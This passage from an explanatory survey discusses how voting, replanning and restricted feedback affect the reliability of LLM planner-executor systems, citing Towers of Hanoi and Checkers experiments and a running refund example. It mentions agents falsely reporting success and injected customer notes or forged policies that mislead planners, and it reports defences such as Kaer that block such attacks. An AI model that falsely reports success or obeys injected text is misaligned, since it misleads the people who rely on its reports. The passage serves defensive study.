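Voting is a defence against accumulating errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it to solve the 20-disc Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned only the next move and the resulting position. For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

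Suppose one answer is right with probability $p$ and every wrong answer is the same. If the winner needs a lead of $k$ votes, the right answer wins with probability

$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 95\%$ and $k = 3$, each step is right more than 99.98% of the time. The ten-step chain that succeeded 60% of the time in the serial model would then succeed over 99.8% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long tasks don't need many more votes per step than short ones. Each step needs at least three model calls. Meyerson and colleagues kept this affordable by using a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and completed the whole puzzle without an error.

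The formula also shows when voting does harm. If each vote has a 40% chance of going to the right answer and a 60% chance of going to a single wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a right result to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to under 2%.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this problem in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two rows of pieces. With 11 pieces of each colour, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 14% of runs when each move was a separate call, and voting raised this to 76%. With 12 pieces, voting reached only 16%. At a few positions the model chose the same wrong move more than half the time, so extra votes made that move more likely to win. The paper's alternative method, also called LEAD, makes the model plan eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagree, which can reveal that a move leads to a dead end. It solved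 the puzzle in 100% of runs with 11 pieces and 56% with 12.

Both experiments gave the model a correct strategy and the division into steps, so they tested whether models can carry out a sound plan but not whether they can detect a wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and leave voting on the plan to future work, although they report promising early trials in which agents voted on how to split up the multiplication of large numbers.

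In the refund run, voting among executors would not help, because they would all read the same 90-day limit and vote to pay. Voting among several planners might help if most of them wrote "30 days". If the planners all lacked the policy and 60% wrote "90 days" while the rest wrote "30 days", the formula gives the right limit only a 23% chance of winning. If they all copied a forged policy, the vote would be unanimous, and LEAD would also accept it, since it looks ahead only when there is disagreement.

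Pushkin and Abbé found that different models fail at different positions and suggested combining models, but did not test this. Combining models would offer less protection against a plausible false fact, because models often chose the same wrong answer in the multiple-choice tests.

### Returning results so that the planner can revise the plan

Replanning can remove the false premise, but only if something triggers it. Xu and colleagues ran their systems with and without replanning. On the harder programs, replanning raised VERIMAP's success rate from 31% to 41% but did not improve the rate for the planner with general checks. The general checker had apparently approved every wrong program, so it would have triggered few new plans. On Olympiad mathematics, replanning added 9 percentage points for VERIMAP and 5 for the other system.

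These gains do not show how often planners corrected a false belief. A new plan can also succeed because it divides the work better or because the executor is luckier the second time, and Xu and colleagues did not separate these causes.

What the planner learns from a failure matters as much as being told that there was one. VERIMAP's planner receives its old plan, along with the inputs and outputs of the failed subtask and of those leading up to it. In the refund run, the effect would depend on what this record contained:

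- If every test passes, the planner receives no record and the 90-day limit stays.
- If the order database times out, the record contains nothing about refund periods. The planner might split the search into three 30-day batches and still pay all 300 customers.
- If the payment system rejects an order with the message "refundable until 3 March", the planner has evidence against its limit and can change it or open the policy.

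The timeout case matches the most common response in Wang and colleagues' failed runs, which was to take a new action based on the old assumption. Restoring an earlier state has the same weakness if the planner learns nothing new before acting again.

Without new evidence, a planner may repeat its mistake or replace it with another. If it wrote "14 days" in the second plan, it would also write tests for 14 days, and the new plan would pass them, just as the old plan could have passed its own tests. VERIMAP prevents endless revision by stopping after five rounds and reporting a failure. Xu and colleagues suggest analysing the type of error and the pattern across attempts instead of giving the planner the full history, but this too is untested.

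#### Limiting what agents can tell the planner

Feedback that lets a planner correct itself can also mislead it, as with the customer's note about a 90-day refund period in the earlier example. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by barring agents from sending the planner free text. An agent that fails chooses a reason from a fixed list, and the planner receives a standard description of that problem and of the repairs the planner may make. The filter in the deceptive-resumes experiment is similar but less restrictive, because it rewrites agents' descriptions instead of replacing them.

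The restriction causes some tasks to fail, because a fixed reason can leave out details the planner needs. On harmless tasks that required replanning, Kaer completed 64% with one model and 66% with another. ControlValve, an earlier defence that confines replanning to routes approved at the start, completed 54% and 34%. Kaer was therefore less restrictive than ControlValve, but comparing two defended systems doesn't show how many tasks fail in total because free text was removed.

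Kaer's basic design does not check whether an agent's output is correct. Mallick and colleagues also tested an extension in which a language model checks each output and can trigger replanning when an agent falsely reports success. This raised the share of attacks blocked from about 87% to 97%. The fixed list of failure reasons keeps the customer's note from reaching the planner through a failure report, but it also blocks an executor's message that the figure in the policy is 30 days. The executor could at most choose a reason such as "required information is missing", which would correct the plan only if the planner responded by adding a step to open the policy.
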